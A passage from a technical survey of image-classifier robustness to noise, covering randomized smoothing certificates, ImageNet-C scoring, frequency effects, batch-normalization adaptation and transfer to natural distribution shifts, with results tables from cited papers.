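| 0 / 0 | 80.4% | 50.8% |
| 0.1 / 0.1 | 79.2% | 49.2% |
| 0.6 / 0.1 | 58.8% | 47.9% |
| 0.1 / 0.6 | 53.8% | 49.4% |
| 0.6 / 0.6 | 53.3% | 49.7% |

Caiado and Hahsler conclude that dropout disrupts memory but largely spares reasoning. The table does not support this. With dropout off, average accuracy on the reasoning questions was already at the 50% level expected from guessing, so dropout could not lower it further. A fair test would need models that can answer both kinds of question with dropout off.

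They also report that 10 of the 19 models were more accurate without dropout and describe the losses as severe, but only three models lost ten points or more at the mild rate of 0.1. The largest loss was in a RoBERTa model already specialized in answering questions, which fell from 73.5% to 49.7%. The accuracy of one GPT-Neo model did not vary at all over 100 passes. The model may be very stable, or dropout may never have been active in it. Checking whether individual activations change from pass to pass would settle this, and is worth doing before interpreting any low spread under dropout as confidence.

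## Guarantees from noisy votes: randomized smoothing

A noise test normally gives an average, such as 91% accuracy on noisy images. Randomized smoothing turns a similar test into a proof that no change smaller than a certain size can alter the answer for an image, even if an attacker chooses the change. The proof applies to a new classifier rather than the original network. This classifier runs the network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common answer. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the strongest such guarantee for Gaussian noise. Other researchers have done the same for uniform noise, deleted pixels and randomly replaced pixels, and each type of noise protects against a different kind of change.

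### From votes to a radius

Let f be the original network, called the base classifier, and let ε be Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Write p_A for the probability that f(x + ε) is class A, the most common answer. (A plain p still means the probability of replacing a pixel.) If p_A is above one half, the voting classifier's answer stays A under every change to x shorter than

R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

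The certified radius R, measured in ordinary (ℓ2) distance, equals σ when 84% of noisy copies are classified as A and 2σ when 97.7% are. The same formula gives the distance to the boundary of a linear classifier, but the guarantee holds for any base classifier.

The proof looks for the worst possible base classifier. Suppose an attacker changes the image from x to x + δ. The noisy copies then form a cloud centred on x + δ instead of x. All we know about f is that it answers A on a share p_A of the old cloud. To make A as rare as possible in the new cloud, f should answer A at the points that are common in the old cloud but rare in the new one. At a point z, the density of the new cloud divided by that of the old one is

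exp[(δ·(z − x) − ‖δ‖²/2) / σ²].

This ratio depends only on how far z lies from x in the direction of δ. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, with A on the near side. The Neyman–Pearson lemma, a result from hypothesis testing, guarantees that no other classifier does worse.

If A holds a share p_A of the old cloud, the flat boundary lies σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. Moving the image towards the boundary by ‖δ‖ reduces A's share to Φ(Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ), which stays above one half as long as ‖δ‖ is less than σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

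Cohen and colleagues also proved that this radius is the largest that the vote share alone can guarantee. For any longer change to the input, some base classifier with the same p_A gives a different majority answer.

### One hundred thousand votes

Nobody can calculate p_A exactly for a neural network, so the procedure estimates it. It first uses 100 noisy copies to guess the winning class. It then draws 100,000 fresh copies, counts the votes for that class and calculates a lower bound on p_A that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If the bound is not above one half, the procedure abstains.

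Suppose all 100,000 copies agree. If the true probability were p_A, this would happen with probability p_A^100,000, which equals 0.001 when

p_A = 0.001^(1/100,000) ≈ 0.99993.

That is the lower bound, and Φ⁻¹(0.99993) is about 3.8, so the certified radius is 3.8σ.

No image can get a larger radius from this number of copies, however robust the classifier is. The limit is 0.95 at σ = 0.25 and 1.9 at σ = 0.5. More copies help very little, because a radius of 5σ would take about 24 million unanimous votes. (The main results table in the paper credits its certificates at radius 2 to σ = 0.5, which is impossible for this reason. The appendix correctly lists σ = 1.)

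### Uniform noise and total change

Uniform noise suits changes measured by ℓ1 length, the sum of the absolute changes to all pixel values. If the noise in each pixel is uniform between −a and a, the noisy copies of an image x are spread evenly over a cube with sides of length 2a. Changing the image by δ shifts the cube by δ, and the old and new cubes share a fraction Π(1 − |δᵢ|/2a) of their volume, provided no pixel value changes by more than 2a. This fraction is at least 1 − ‖δ‖₁/2a.

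In the worst case, every copy in the part that the shift removes had voted for A, and every copy in the part it adds votes for something else. The winning share then falls by at most ‖δ‖₁/2a, so it stays above one half if

‖δ‖₁ < 2a(p_A − 1/2).

*Tight Certificates of Adversarial Robustness for Randomly Smoothed Classifiers* (Lee, Yuan and colleagues, 2019) derives this radius. With a = 1 and 90% of the votes, the radius is 0.8, which covers a change of just under 0.8 to one value or just under 0.1 to each of eight values.

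Yang, Duan and colleagues (2020), in *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes*, found a rule for the ℓ1 radius that covers uniform, Gaussian and Laplace noise. The radius is the number t for which a single noise draw falls below t with probability p_A. The table compares the noises at matched strength by giving each radius in multiples of the noise's standard deviation.

| Share of votes for A | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
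|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.69 | 0.52 | 0.36 |
| 90% | 1.39 | 1.28 | 1.14 |
| 99% | 1.70 | 2.33 | 2.77 |

Uniform noise gives the largest radius unless the vote is nearly unanimous. In the ImageNet tests by Yang and colleagues, it certified 55% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and 25% at a radius of 4, compared with 48% and 14% for Laplace noise. Because the radius cannot exceed a, a must be at least 4 to certify a radius of 4. If pixels run from 0 to 1, such noise spans at least eight times the range from black to white.

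For Gaussian noise, however, the same number is an ℓ2 radius, so the guarantee covers many more changes. A change of ℓ2 length 1 spread evenly over a 224 by 224 colour image has an ℓ1 length of 388, far outside any of the certificates above.

Neither noise helps much against an attacker who may alter every pixel by up to some fixed amount. Yang and colleagues proved that, for accurate classifiers, when the input dimension d is high, vote shares alone cannot certify robustness to such changes much beyond the order of 1/√d per value. For ImageNet, 1/√d is 0.0026, less than one brightness step.

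### Deleted and replaced pixels

Some attacks change only a few pixels but change them drastically. To certify against these, Levine and Feizi (2019), in *Robustness Certificates for Sparse Adversarial Attacks by Randomized Ablation*, kept k random pixels of each copy and deleted the rest. Their guarantee comes from counting. Suppose an attacker has altered m of the image's d pixels. There are C(d, k) ways to choose the k pixels to keep, and C(d−m, k) of them miss all the altered pixels. In those cases the base classifier receives exactly the same input as before the attack, so its vote cannot change. The winning share therefore falls by at most

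Δ = 1 − C(d−m, k) / C(d, k),

and the answer is safe if p_A − Δ is above one half. For an MNIST digit with 784 pixels, k = 45 and m = 8, Δ is about 0.38, so the winner needs 88% of the votes.

With k = 45, the voting classifier classified 96.7% of MNIST digits correctly, and its median certificate covered 8 altered pixels. On ImageNet, it kept 1,000 of 50,176 pixels per copy and classified 61% of images correctly, with a median certificate of 16 pixels.

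Lee and colleagues instead replaced colour values at random. Each value stayed the same with a fixed probability and otherwise changed to one of the other 255 levels, all equally likely. Smoothing with this noise certified 53.8% of ImageNet images against a change to any one colour value and 17.6% against changes to any seven. Gaussian noise certified 37.2% and 13.8%, so matching the noise to the attack certified clearly more images.

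Deletion gave better results than replacement, with a median ImageNet certificate of 16 whole pixels, compared with a single colour value for replacement. Levine and Feizi attribute this to the code they gave deleted pixels. No real colour has that code, so the base classifier could distinguish genuine pixels from deleted ones, whereas randomly replaced values have no such marker. They calculated that, with about 10% of values kept, a copy with deletions carries more than twice as much information about the original image as one with replacements.

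A similar argument works for salt-and-pepper noise that replaces each pixel with probability p. If the noise replaces all m pixels that an attack altered, the noisy copy is the same as it would have been without the attack. This happens with probability p^m, so the attack lowers the winning share of the votes by at most 1 − p^m. At p = 0.9, altering one pixel lowers the share by at most 10 percentage points, and the argument can certify at most six altered pixels. It certifies nothing at p = 0.5 or below, which includes most settings in ordinary salt-and-pepper tests.

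### Certified accuracy, and where it comes from

Certified accuracy at radius r is the share of test images that the voting classifier gets right with a certified radius of at least r. The table gives published results for ImageNet, with radii measured in ℓ2 length. Each figure uses the best σ tested for that radius, except in the last row.

| Method | r = 0.5 | r = 1.0 | r = 1.5 | r = 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
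| Cohen and colleagues, noise-trained ResNet-50 (2019) | 49% | 37% | 29% | 19% |
| Purpose-built denoiser and ordinary classifier (2020) | 33% | 14% | 6% | – |
| Diffusion denoiser and ordinary classifier (2022) | 71.1% | 54.3% | 38.1% | 29.5% |
| σ chosen for each image (2025) | 60.6% | 48.0% | 33.6% | 17.0% |

The guarantee holds for any base classifier, but it is useful only if that classifier works well on noisy images. Cohen and colleagues therefore trained theirs on images with Gaussian noise of the same σ. Training with a different σ lowered certified accuracy, and too little noise seemed worse than too much. In *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026), which tested uniform noise on CIFAR-10, certified accuracy at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 was 69.8% with noise training and 10.2% without it, about the same as guessing. *Provably Robust Deep Learning via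 Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019) raised certified accuracy on ImageNet at radius 0.5 from 49% to 56% by training the voting classifier adversarially.

A denoiser in front of the classifier removes the need to train the classifier on noisy inputs. The denoiser cleans each noisy copy before the classifier labels it, and the proof still holds because the two together form the base classifier. *Denoised Smoothing* (2020) introduced this method with specially trained denoisers.

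Carlini, Tramèr and colleagues (2022), in *(Certified!!) Adversarial Robustness for Free!*, replaced the denoiser with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove Gaussian noise. A diffusion model takes inputs of the form √α·x + √(1−α)·ξ, where ξ is standard normal noise and α depends on the noise level. To match this form, they chose the level at which (1−α)/α = σ² and multiplied the noisy image by √α. They did not retrain the diffusion model or the classifier. A single denoising step worked better than the usual long sequence, probably because each further step adds noise and loses information about the image. At radius 3, though, this method certified only 13.1% of images, while the best specially trained network reached 23.4%.

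Denoised images still differ slightly from clean ones. *Robustifying Diffusion-Denoised Smoothing Against Covariate Shift* (2025) trained the classifier to be robust to this difference, which raised certified accuracy on MNIST at radius 1.25 from 89.8% to 92.0%.

A small σ cannot certify large radii, while a large σ lowers accuracy. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) therefore lets σ vary between images. The proof then holds only if σ is the same for every perturbed version of an image that it covers. A second voting classifier sets σ, which stays constant within that classifier's own certified radius. The final certified radius is the smaller of the two classifiers' radii.

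The method that varies σ beat an earlier one of the same kind at radii of 0.5, 1.0 and 1.5. But in the same paper's tests, the diffusion method with σ fixed at 0.5 did better at all three radii, with certified accuracies of 64.4%, 52.4% and 34.8%. Varying σ lets one system also certify some images at radius 2, where a fixed σ of 0.5 certifies none. The results from 2022 remain the best in the table.

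### What a certificate leaves out

A certificate covers only the voting classifier. The base classifier used alone may have an adversarial example very close to an image that the voting classifier handles safely. Each certificate also applies to a single image, so even if 49% of test images have one at radius 0.5, a user still has to run the procedure on a new photograph to find out whether it has one. A certified answer can still be wrong, because the certificate guarantees only that the answer stays the same within the radius.

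The certified radii are small compared with everyday changes to an image. Brightening every value in a 224 by 224 colour image by one step out of 255 produces a change of length 1.5, and adding Gaussian noise with σ = 0.1 produces one of about 39. The voting classifier may well give the same answer after either change, but a certificate of radius 1 does not guarantee it.

The guarantees are conservative partly because the proof has to allow for the worst possible base classifier. Lee and colleagues checked every possible change to one or two pixels in black-and-white MNIST digits. The voting classifier withstood all two-pixel changes on 92.6% of images, but their method certified only 77.4%. For one-pixel changes, the figures were closer, at 95.4% and 92.1%.

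Certification is also slow. It took Cohen and colleagues 110 seconds per ImageNet image, and *RRISE* (2026) reports that certifying 50,000 images takes more than 1,500 GPU-hours. A prediction without a radius needed only 100 copies and 0.15 seconds, though the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can exploit abstention with a change slightly smaller than the certified radius, which can bring the vote close to a tie and make the classifier abstain often, even though its true majority answer has not changed.

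*RRISE* reduces the computation by training a second network to predict the vote shares, then adjusting its predictions using calibration data. *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?* (2026) also looks for substitutes that need less computation. Guarantees based on calibration data usually hold on average over similar images, which is weaker than a separate guarantee for each image.

### Votes read as confidence

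Votes on altered copies can also serve as a rough measure of confidence when a company's model returns only its top answer. Pitas and Arbel (2024), in *Just rotate it! Uncertainty estimation in closed-source models via multiple queries*, convert the vote share into a confidence of

1 / (1 + exp(−c·Φ⁻¹(p_A))),

where c is a constant fitted on validation images. Here p_A is the share of copies that give the same answer as the unaltered image.

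Pitas and Arbel measured how well this confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer receives higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means no information. For a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10, votes on 50 copies with Gaussian noise scored 0.65, and votes on 50 rotated copies scored 0.88. Pitas and Arbel blame the weaker Gaussian result on the formula that converts vote share to confidence, and a formula learned from data did make confidence match accuracy more closely. But any formula that always rises with the vote share ranks the images in the same order and cannot change this score, so much of the weakness must lie in the Gaussian votes.

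Vote shares can be misleading as a measure of confidence because they depend on the noise strength. For a linear classifier and an image at distance 0.5 from its boundary, the winning share is 98% at σ = 0.25, 84% at σ = 0.5 and 69% at σ = 1. The certified radius is 0.5 in all three cases because the formula multiplies by σ. Fitting c corrects for the overall noise strength, but the right value also depends on how strongly the network responds to noise around each image, which cannot be determined from the top answers alone.

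The lower bound used for certification also depends on the number of votes. Pitas and Arbel illustrate their method with three altered copies of a picture. The model classifies two as a giraffe and one as a gorilla, which they read as about 67% confidence. With so few votes, the lower bound would be below 2%.

Even a unanimous vote can be wrong. Under strong uniform noise, ResNet-152 answered "bottle" for nearly every noisy picture. If a model does this and also mistakes the clean picture for a bottle, the votes will make it look almost certain. A certificate for "bottle" would be valid, but it would guarantee only that small changes to the picture leave the wrong answer unchanged.

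## Does noise robustness predict reliability in use? ImageNet-C and natural test sets

A classifier in use has to cope with fog, odd camera angles and unfamiliar backgrounds as well as noise. Good results under synthetic noise do not reliably carry over to other kinds of change, although some methods that help with synthetic corruptions also help with natural changes in texture and fine detail. The evidence comes mainly from ImageNet-C and from photographs that differ naturally from a network's training data.

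### ImageNet-C and its scoring

Hendrycks and Dietterich applied 15 corruptions to ImageNet's validation photographs, each at five severities. Three are types of noise: Gaussian noise, shot (Poisson) noise and impulse noise, a coloured version of salt-and-pepper noise. The other 12 are blurs, weather effects such as fog and snow, and digital changes such as lower contrast and JPEG compression.

Some corruptions are harder than others, so they scale each result by the errors of AlexNet, a network from 2012. For one corruption, the corruption error is

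CE = 100 × (E₁ + E₂ + E₃ + E₄ + E₅) / (A₁ + A₂ + A₃ + A₄ + A₅),

where E₁ to E₅ are the tested network's error rates at the five severities and A₁ to A₅ are AlexNet's. The mean corruption error (mCE) is the average of the 15 values, and lower is better. These are some of the scores from 2019.

| Network | Clean error | mCE | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 43.5% | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
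| VGG-19 | 27.6% | 88.9 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 68 |
| VGG-19 with batch normalization | 25.8% | 81.6 | 82 | 83 | 88 | 61 |
| ResNet-50 | 23.9% | 76.7 | 80 | 82 | 83 | 57 |

From AlexNet to ResNet-50, errors on clean images fell by 45%, but errors under Gaussian noise fell by only 20%. Noise makes up a fifth of the mCE, so a network can have a good overall score and still do poorly under noise.

Hendrycks and Dietterich argued that networks had become more accurate without becoming more robust. Their relative corruption error divides the increase in a network's error under corruption by the increase in AlexNet's. Rusak and colleagues measured an average error of 71% for an ordinary ResNet-50 under Gaussian noise, which implies about 89% for AlexNet. So noise added about 47 points to ResNet-50's error and 45 to AlexNet's. However, AlexNet had less accuracy to lose. Robustness did improve when measured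 as the share of clean accuracy kept under noise, which was about 20% for AlexNet and 38% for ResNet-50.

The ImageNet-C rules discourage training on the test corruptions but allow training on others, including uniform noise. Rusak and colleagues found that uniform and Gaussian noise have almost exactly the same effect at matched strength, so training on uniform noise is close to training on the Gaussian noise in the test.

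### Scores in 2026

CLIP still does badly under noise. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype-Based Test-Time Adaptation of Vision-Language Models*, tested it on ImageNet-C without fine-tuning, by comparing each image with the names of the 1,000 classes. Accuracy was 13.0% under Gaussian noise, 14.4% under shot noise and 13.7% under impulse noise, compared with 55.0% under changed brightness. Elastic distortion was about as hard as noise, at 13.6%.

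The paper's default encoder is ViT-B/16, which scored 66.7% on clean ImageNet, but the paper doesn't specify the encoder or severity for its ImageNet-C results. The severity was probably high. Zhang and colleagues' DCBM, which uses a CLIP ViT-B/16, scored 45% under mild Gaussian noise and 5% at severity 5, so an average over all five levels should be well above 13%.

Networks with nearly equal clean accuracy can differ greatly under noise. Preethi, Meeradevi and Arun Prakash (2026), in *uTHCD-C*, fine-tuned nine networks to recognise 156 handwritten Tamil characters. They added noise to the original 64 by 64 pixel images before enlarging them to 224 by 224. The last two columns are averages over five severities.

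| Network | Clean | Gaussian, σ = 30/255 | Gaussian, average | Lower contrast, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt | 97.8% | 97.8% | 97.3% | 61.5% |
| EfficientNet | 97.8% | 84.7% | 71.5% | 96.8% |
| RegNet | 97.7% | 68.4% | 59.3% | 79.4% |
| Swin | 97.6% | 97.6% | 93.3% | 65.9% |
| ShuffleNet | 97.3% | 11.2% | 25.7% | 81.1% |
| MnasNet | 97.1% | 0.7% | 0.8% | 80.9% |
| VGG-16 | 97.0% | 96.4% | 86.1% | 77.2% |
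| GoogLeNet | 96.3% | 94.7% | 90.0% | 76.8% |
| SqueezeNet | 95.7% | 94.9% | 82.2% | 75.6% |

Clean accuracy was a very poor predictor of accuracy under noise at σ = 30/255 (about 0.12 on a 0-to-1 scale), with a rank correlation of only 0.13. MnasNet fell to chance level. Its small size alone does not explain this, because SqueezeNet has even fewer parameters and lost less than a percentage point.

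Salt-and-pepper noise was much more harmful than Gaussian noise. No network averaged above 23% accuracy over levels from p = 0.03 to p = 0.25. The salt-and-pepper noise was stronger than the Gaussian noise at every severity, but strength cannot fully explain the difference. After clipping, salt-and-pepper noise at p = 0.06 is at most about as strong as Gaussian noise at σ = 60/255, the strongest Gaussian level tested. ConvNeXt's Gaussian average of 97.3% implies an accuracy of at least about 95% at that Gaussian level, while its salt-and-pepper average of 22.9% implies at most 57% at p = 0.06, provided accuracy falls as p rises.

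At similar strength, specks harmed ConvNeXt much more than Gaussian noise did, the reverse of the pattern in the CLIP concept models. This is possibly because specks on a page look like bits of ink, and enlargement makes each one cover about 12 pixels. Training on other noises may not fix this, since Akbiyik (2019), in *Data Augmentation in Training CNNs*, found that such training left an 18-layer ResNet poorly protected against salt-and-pepper noise.

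For models that answer questions about images, the measured effect of noise depends on how much the questions require the image. Rossigneux and colleagues tested LLaVA-1.5-7B, which passes CLIP's image features to a language model. They used their own method to keep 144 of the 576 image patches, and the model scored 0.320 out of 1 on MM-VET, a set of open-ended questions. Gaussian noise lowered the score to 0.251 at σ = 1 and 0.155 at σ = 3. Salt-and-pepper noise had no effect at p = 0.1 and lowered the score to 0.237 at p = 0.5.

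On ScienceQA, a multiple-choice test, accuracy fell only from 68.8% on clean images to 64.0% at σ = 3. Models can answer many ScienceQA questions from the text alone, so the small drop does not show that the model could still interpret the noisy images.

We also can't use the MM-VET scores to rank the two noises, because the scale of σ is uncertain. Rossigneux and colleagues give σ on a scale from 0 to 1 and describe σ = 1 as clearly visible grain. But on that scale, noise at σ = 1 would turn more than 60% of mid-grey pixel values fully black or white.

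### Noise across spatial frequencies

One explanation for the harm done by noise is that it obscures fine detail first. Fine detail depends on high spatial frequencies, where brightness changes quickly across an image. A smooth sky has mostly low frequencies, while fur and sharp edges also have high ones. The Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns, each with its own frequency and direction. If every pixel has an independent error with variance σ², every wave pattern receives the same expected noise power. Photographs have most of their power at low frequencies, so the noise obscures the weaker high frequencies first.

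Independent uniform noise has the same flat spectrum as Gaussian noise, and so does the random part of salt-and-pepper noise once we separate out the loss of contrast. Frequency can therefore help explain why noise and fog affect networks differently, but not why Gaussian and salt-and-pepper noise have different effects at matched strength.

In *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision*, Yin, Gontijo Lopes and colleagues (2019) trained and tested ImageNet networks on images containing only high frequencies. The networks reached 50% accuracy using features nearly invisible to people. With only low frequencies, which made the pictures look like simple blobs of colour, accuracy still exceeded 30%. Training on ordinary photographs does not particularly discourage a network from using fragile high-frequency detail, because it helps with the training task.

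They then added one wave pattern at a time to CIFAR-10 images, keeping its total size fixed. An ordinary network was highly sensitive to all but the lowest frequencies. Training with Gaussian noise or adversarial examples made networks much more robust to high frequencies but less robust to the lowest ones. When the added noise contained only the very lowest frequencies, the ordinary network made fewer than half as many errors as either of the other two.

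This explains a trade-off on the corruption tests. Both kinds of training helped with noise and many types of blur, but hurt with fog and low contrast, which mostly change low frequencies. On CIFAR-10-C's most severe contrast setting, an ordinary network scored 85.7% and an adversarially trained one 55.3%. Filtering high frequencies out of the input images also improved accuracy under noise and blur and reduced it under fog and low contrast.

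The Tamil networks show a similar trade-off, although Preethi and colleagues did not train any of them on noise. Across the nine networks, the rank correlation between average accuracy under Gaussian noise and under lower contrast is −0.83. ConvNeXt was the best network under noise and the worst under low contrast. Nine networks are a small sample, but a Gaussian noise test would have been a poor way to choose among them for reading faded documents.

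However, frequency does not fully predict which training will help. Yin and colleagues trained a network on random noise with the same average power as fog at every frequency. The network became more robust to low-frequency waves but less accurate on fog. At the highest fog severity, it scored 46.3%, compared with 74.3% for the ordinary network. Real fog lightens the scene and weakens its contrast in a structured way, which random noise with the same spectrum does not do.

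AutoAugment, a learned mixture of more varied image changes, improved accuracy on nearly all the CIFAR-10-C corruptions and had the best overall result.

### Lost information or wrong statistics?

Some of the accuracy lost to noise can be recovered without retraining or labels. In use, batch normalization rescales each channel with a mean and standard deviation stored from training. Noise shifts a channel's actual statistics away from the stored ones. If it doubles the variance, for example, dividing by the stored standard deviation leaves the values 41% more spread out than they were in training.

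Noise that averages zero can also shift the average, because a unit that replaces negative inputs with zero raises it, just as clipping does at a black pixel.

*Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation* (2020) corrects the statistics with unlabelled test images. Let μ_s be a channel's average on the training data and μ_t its average on n corrupted images. The corrected average is

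μ = (N·μ_s + n·μ_t) / (N + n),

where N sets how much weight the training data receive. The variance has the same formula. With N = 16 and only four test images, the training data supply 80% of the estimate, which protects against relying on a tiny sample.

The correction lowered ResNet-50's mCE from 76.7 to 62.2, a reduction of about a fifth in its errors relative to AlexNet's. It did not change the weights, so the information needed for the extra correct answers had survived the corruption. *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness* (2020) independently found that the same kind of correction significantly improves robustness. The correction cannot restore everything, however. In the example of doubled variance, rescaling brings the spread back to normal, but half of the variance is still noise.

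The method suits a camera with a lasting fault, which produces many images with the same corruption, better than a stream of unrelated uploads, which may have no single set of correct statistics. *Specification Overfitting in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) quotes the related criticism that ImageNet-C only tests models with "zero prior knowledge" of the corruption, even when the same corruption recurs. ImageNet-C would therefore underestimate the accuracy an adaptive system could reach on the faulty camera's images.

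Wrong batch-normalization statistics might also explain the strangest result on the Tamil characters. MnasNet's accuracy averaged 0.8% over the five Gaussian levels, so it was at most about 4% even at σ = 10/255, where the noise is barely visible and should leave a handwritten character legible. The four networks that lost the most accuracy all use batch normalization, while ConvNeXt and Swin use layer normalization, which calculates new statistics for each image. But VGG-16 and GoogLeNet also had batch normalization and held up well. Re-estimating MnasNet's statistics on noisy characters would be an easy way to test this explanation.

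Newer models often have no stored statistics to correct. In SigLIP, an image and text model similar to CLIP, a simple correction to the final representation recovered very little. Zaigrajew, Baniecki and colleagues (2026), in *SWORDBENCH*, used images from ten ImageNet classes, with and without shot noise. Most of their methods found a direction v in the representation that separated noisy images from clean ones perfectly. They then removed each noisy image's component along that direction:

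h̄ = h − (v·h)v.

Even the best method recovered only 7% of the lost accuracy, so although noise was easy to detect, its damage was not confined to one direction. Deleting the component along v is a cruder repair than re-estimating averages and variances, which returns the component to its usual value. Correcting all of SigLIP's dimensions might recover more accuracy.

### From synthetic noise to natural change

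Comparing scores on synthetic and natural test sets can be misleading, because more accurate networks tend to do better on both. The two scores could rise together without robustness to noise making any difference. *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (2020) deals with this by asking whether a network does better than its clean accuracy predicts. It defines effective robustness as

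ρ = acc_shifted − β(acc_clean),

where β is a curve fitted to networks that had no special robustness training. It gives the accuracy that such networks typically reach on the shifted test set.

Suppose ordinary networks with 76% clean accuracy score 64% on a new set of photographs, and those with 74% score 62%. A robustness method lowers one network's clean accuracy from 76% to 74% but leaves its score on the new photographs at 64%. Its effective robustness rises from 0 to +2 points only because its clean accuracy fell. The paper therefore also reports relative robustness, the change in shifted accuracy that the method caused, which is zero here.

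The study covered 204 ImageNet models and 213 test conditions. The natural tests included new photographs gathered in the same way as ImageNet's, objects in unusual positions, and neighbouring video frames. Robustness to synthetic changes, including noise, often carried over to these tests only a little or not at all. Few models had both positive effective robustness and positive relative robustness on the natural tests, and none had large amounts of both. Training on larger and more varied datasets was the main approach that helped, but it still left large gaps.

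Hendrycks, Dorundo and colleagues (2020) were more hopeful in *The Many Faces of Robustness*. They tested models on four new datasets, which covered changes in image style, blurriness, geographic location and camera operation, among others. Larger models and artificial alterations of the training images improved accuracy on some of these, and gains on synthetic benchmarks could carry over to them. A new augmentation method outperformed models pretrained with 1,000 times as much labelled data. But the methods that consistently helped with texture and local image statistics did not help with some other changes, such as geography, and no method improved robustness on every test.

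The two studies are largely compatible, since the first shows that transfer from noise to natural test sets cannot be assumed and the second shows that it sometimes happens. The frequency results suggest where to expect it. Training on noise tends to make a network rely less on fine detail, which could help when blur or a change of style alters that detail, but it does not teach the network what a stove or a house looks like in another country.

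Results from Huang and colleagues (2026) show that accuracy on natural test sets can also improve without any gain in accuracy under noise. They compared CLIP with two methods that adjust its predictions as test images arrive. TDA stores the features of images that CLIP classified confidently, while PTA, their own method, keeps a running average for each class. The figures below for natural test sets are averages over ImageNet-V2 (newly collected photographs), ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because networks misclassified them), ImageNet-R (artworks and other renditions) and ImageNet-Sketch.

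| Method | Four natural test sets | Gaussian | Shot | Impulse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 57.2% | 13.0% | 14.4% | 13.7% |
| TDA | 63.9% | 9.6% | 11.5% | 11.2% |
| PTA | 64.5% | 12.9% | 15.2% | 13.9% |

Both methods improved CLIP by about seven points on the natural sets, but under noise TDA made it two to three points worse and PTA hardly changed it. This is probably because both methods learn from CLIP's own predictions, most of which are wrong under heavy noise. Anyone who tested only with noise would have concluded that TDA makes CLIP less robust.

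Larger models tend to be more robust overall, but we can infer little from this about noise in particular. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models, trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion images, against six families of image changes, including ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R. After the changes, ResNet-50 misclassified close to 50% of the images it had originally classified correctly. The figure was 10.3% for DINOv2-G, a model with 1.1 billion parameters that learned from unlabelled images.

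A tenfold increase in parameters was associated with about 13 percentage points fewer failures, and a tenfold increase in training data with about three points fewer. Larger models usually also had more training data, and when Zimmerli and colleagues fitted both factors together, the effect of data shrank to half a point. DINOv2-G, trained on a carefully selected dataset, did slightly better than SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images.

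If the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions counted equally, the three noises made up a thirtieth of the overall score. The study's "random perturbations" are changes in hue, saturation, contrast and brightness, not pixel noise. The averages don't show whether the models that resisted noise also handled artworks well. That would require each model's scores, adjusted for clean accuracy.

### When noise is the hazard

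A noise test is direct evidence of reliability when the classifier will face noisy images, such as those taken at night, with very short exposures, or received over a faulty connection. The test noise then mainly needs to resemble the real noise, and it matters less whether robustness carries over to fog or new backgrounds.

Gaussian noise with one fixed σ only roughly approximates the noise from a camera in low light, as the smartphone photographs of Song and Rodríguez Muñoz showed. The number of photons reaching a pixel varies randomly by about the square root of its average, so the error relative to brightness is larger in dark areas. It is about 10% for a pixel that collects 100 photons and about 1% for one that collects 10,000. Errors at neighbouring pixels are also correlated, so the noise has more power at low frequencies than at high ones, and training on independent noise may give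 less protection there.

The most convincing test is to photograph the same still scenes with the camera itself in good and poor light, adjusting the exposure so that brightness matches, and compare the classifier's accuracy on the two sets. If that is impractical, the next best test is to measure the camera's noise at several brightness levels and simulate it before image processing and compression. For impulse noise from a faulty link, the tester should corrupt the transmitted file, because one wrong bit in a compressed image can damage a whole block instead of a single pixel.

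Synthetic noise may miss the main problem even in an application as specific as reading documents. On old paper, for example, faded ink could matter more than sensor noise. Preethi and colleagues caution that their results do not show how the networks would perform on naturally degraded pages.
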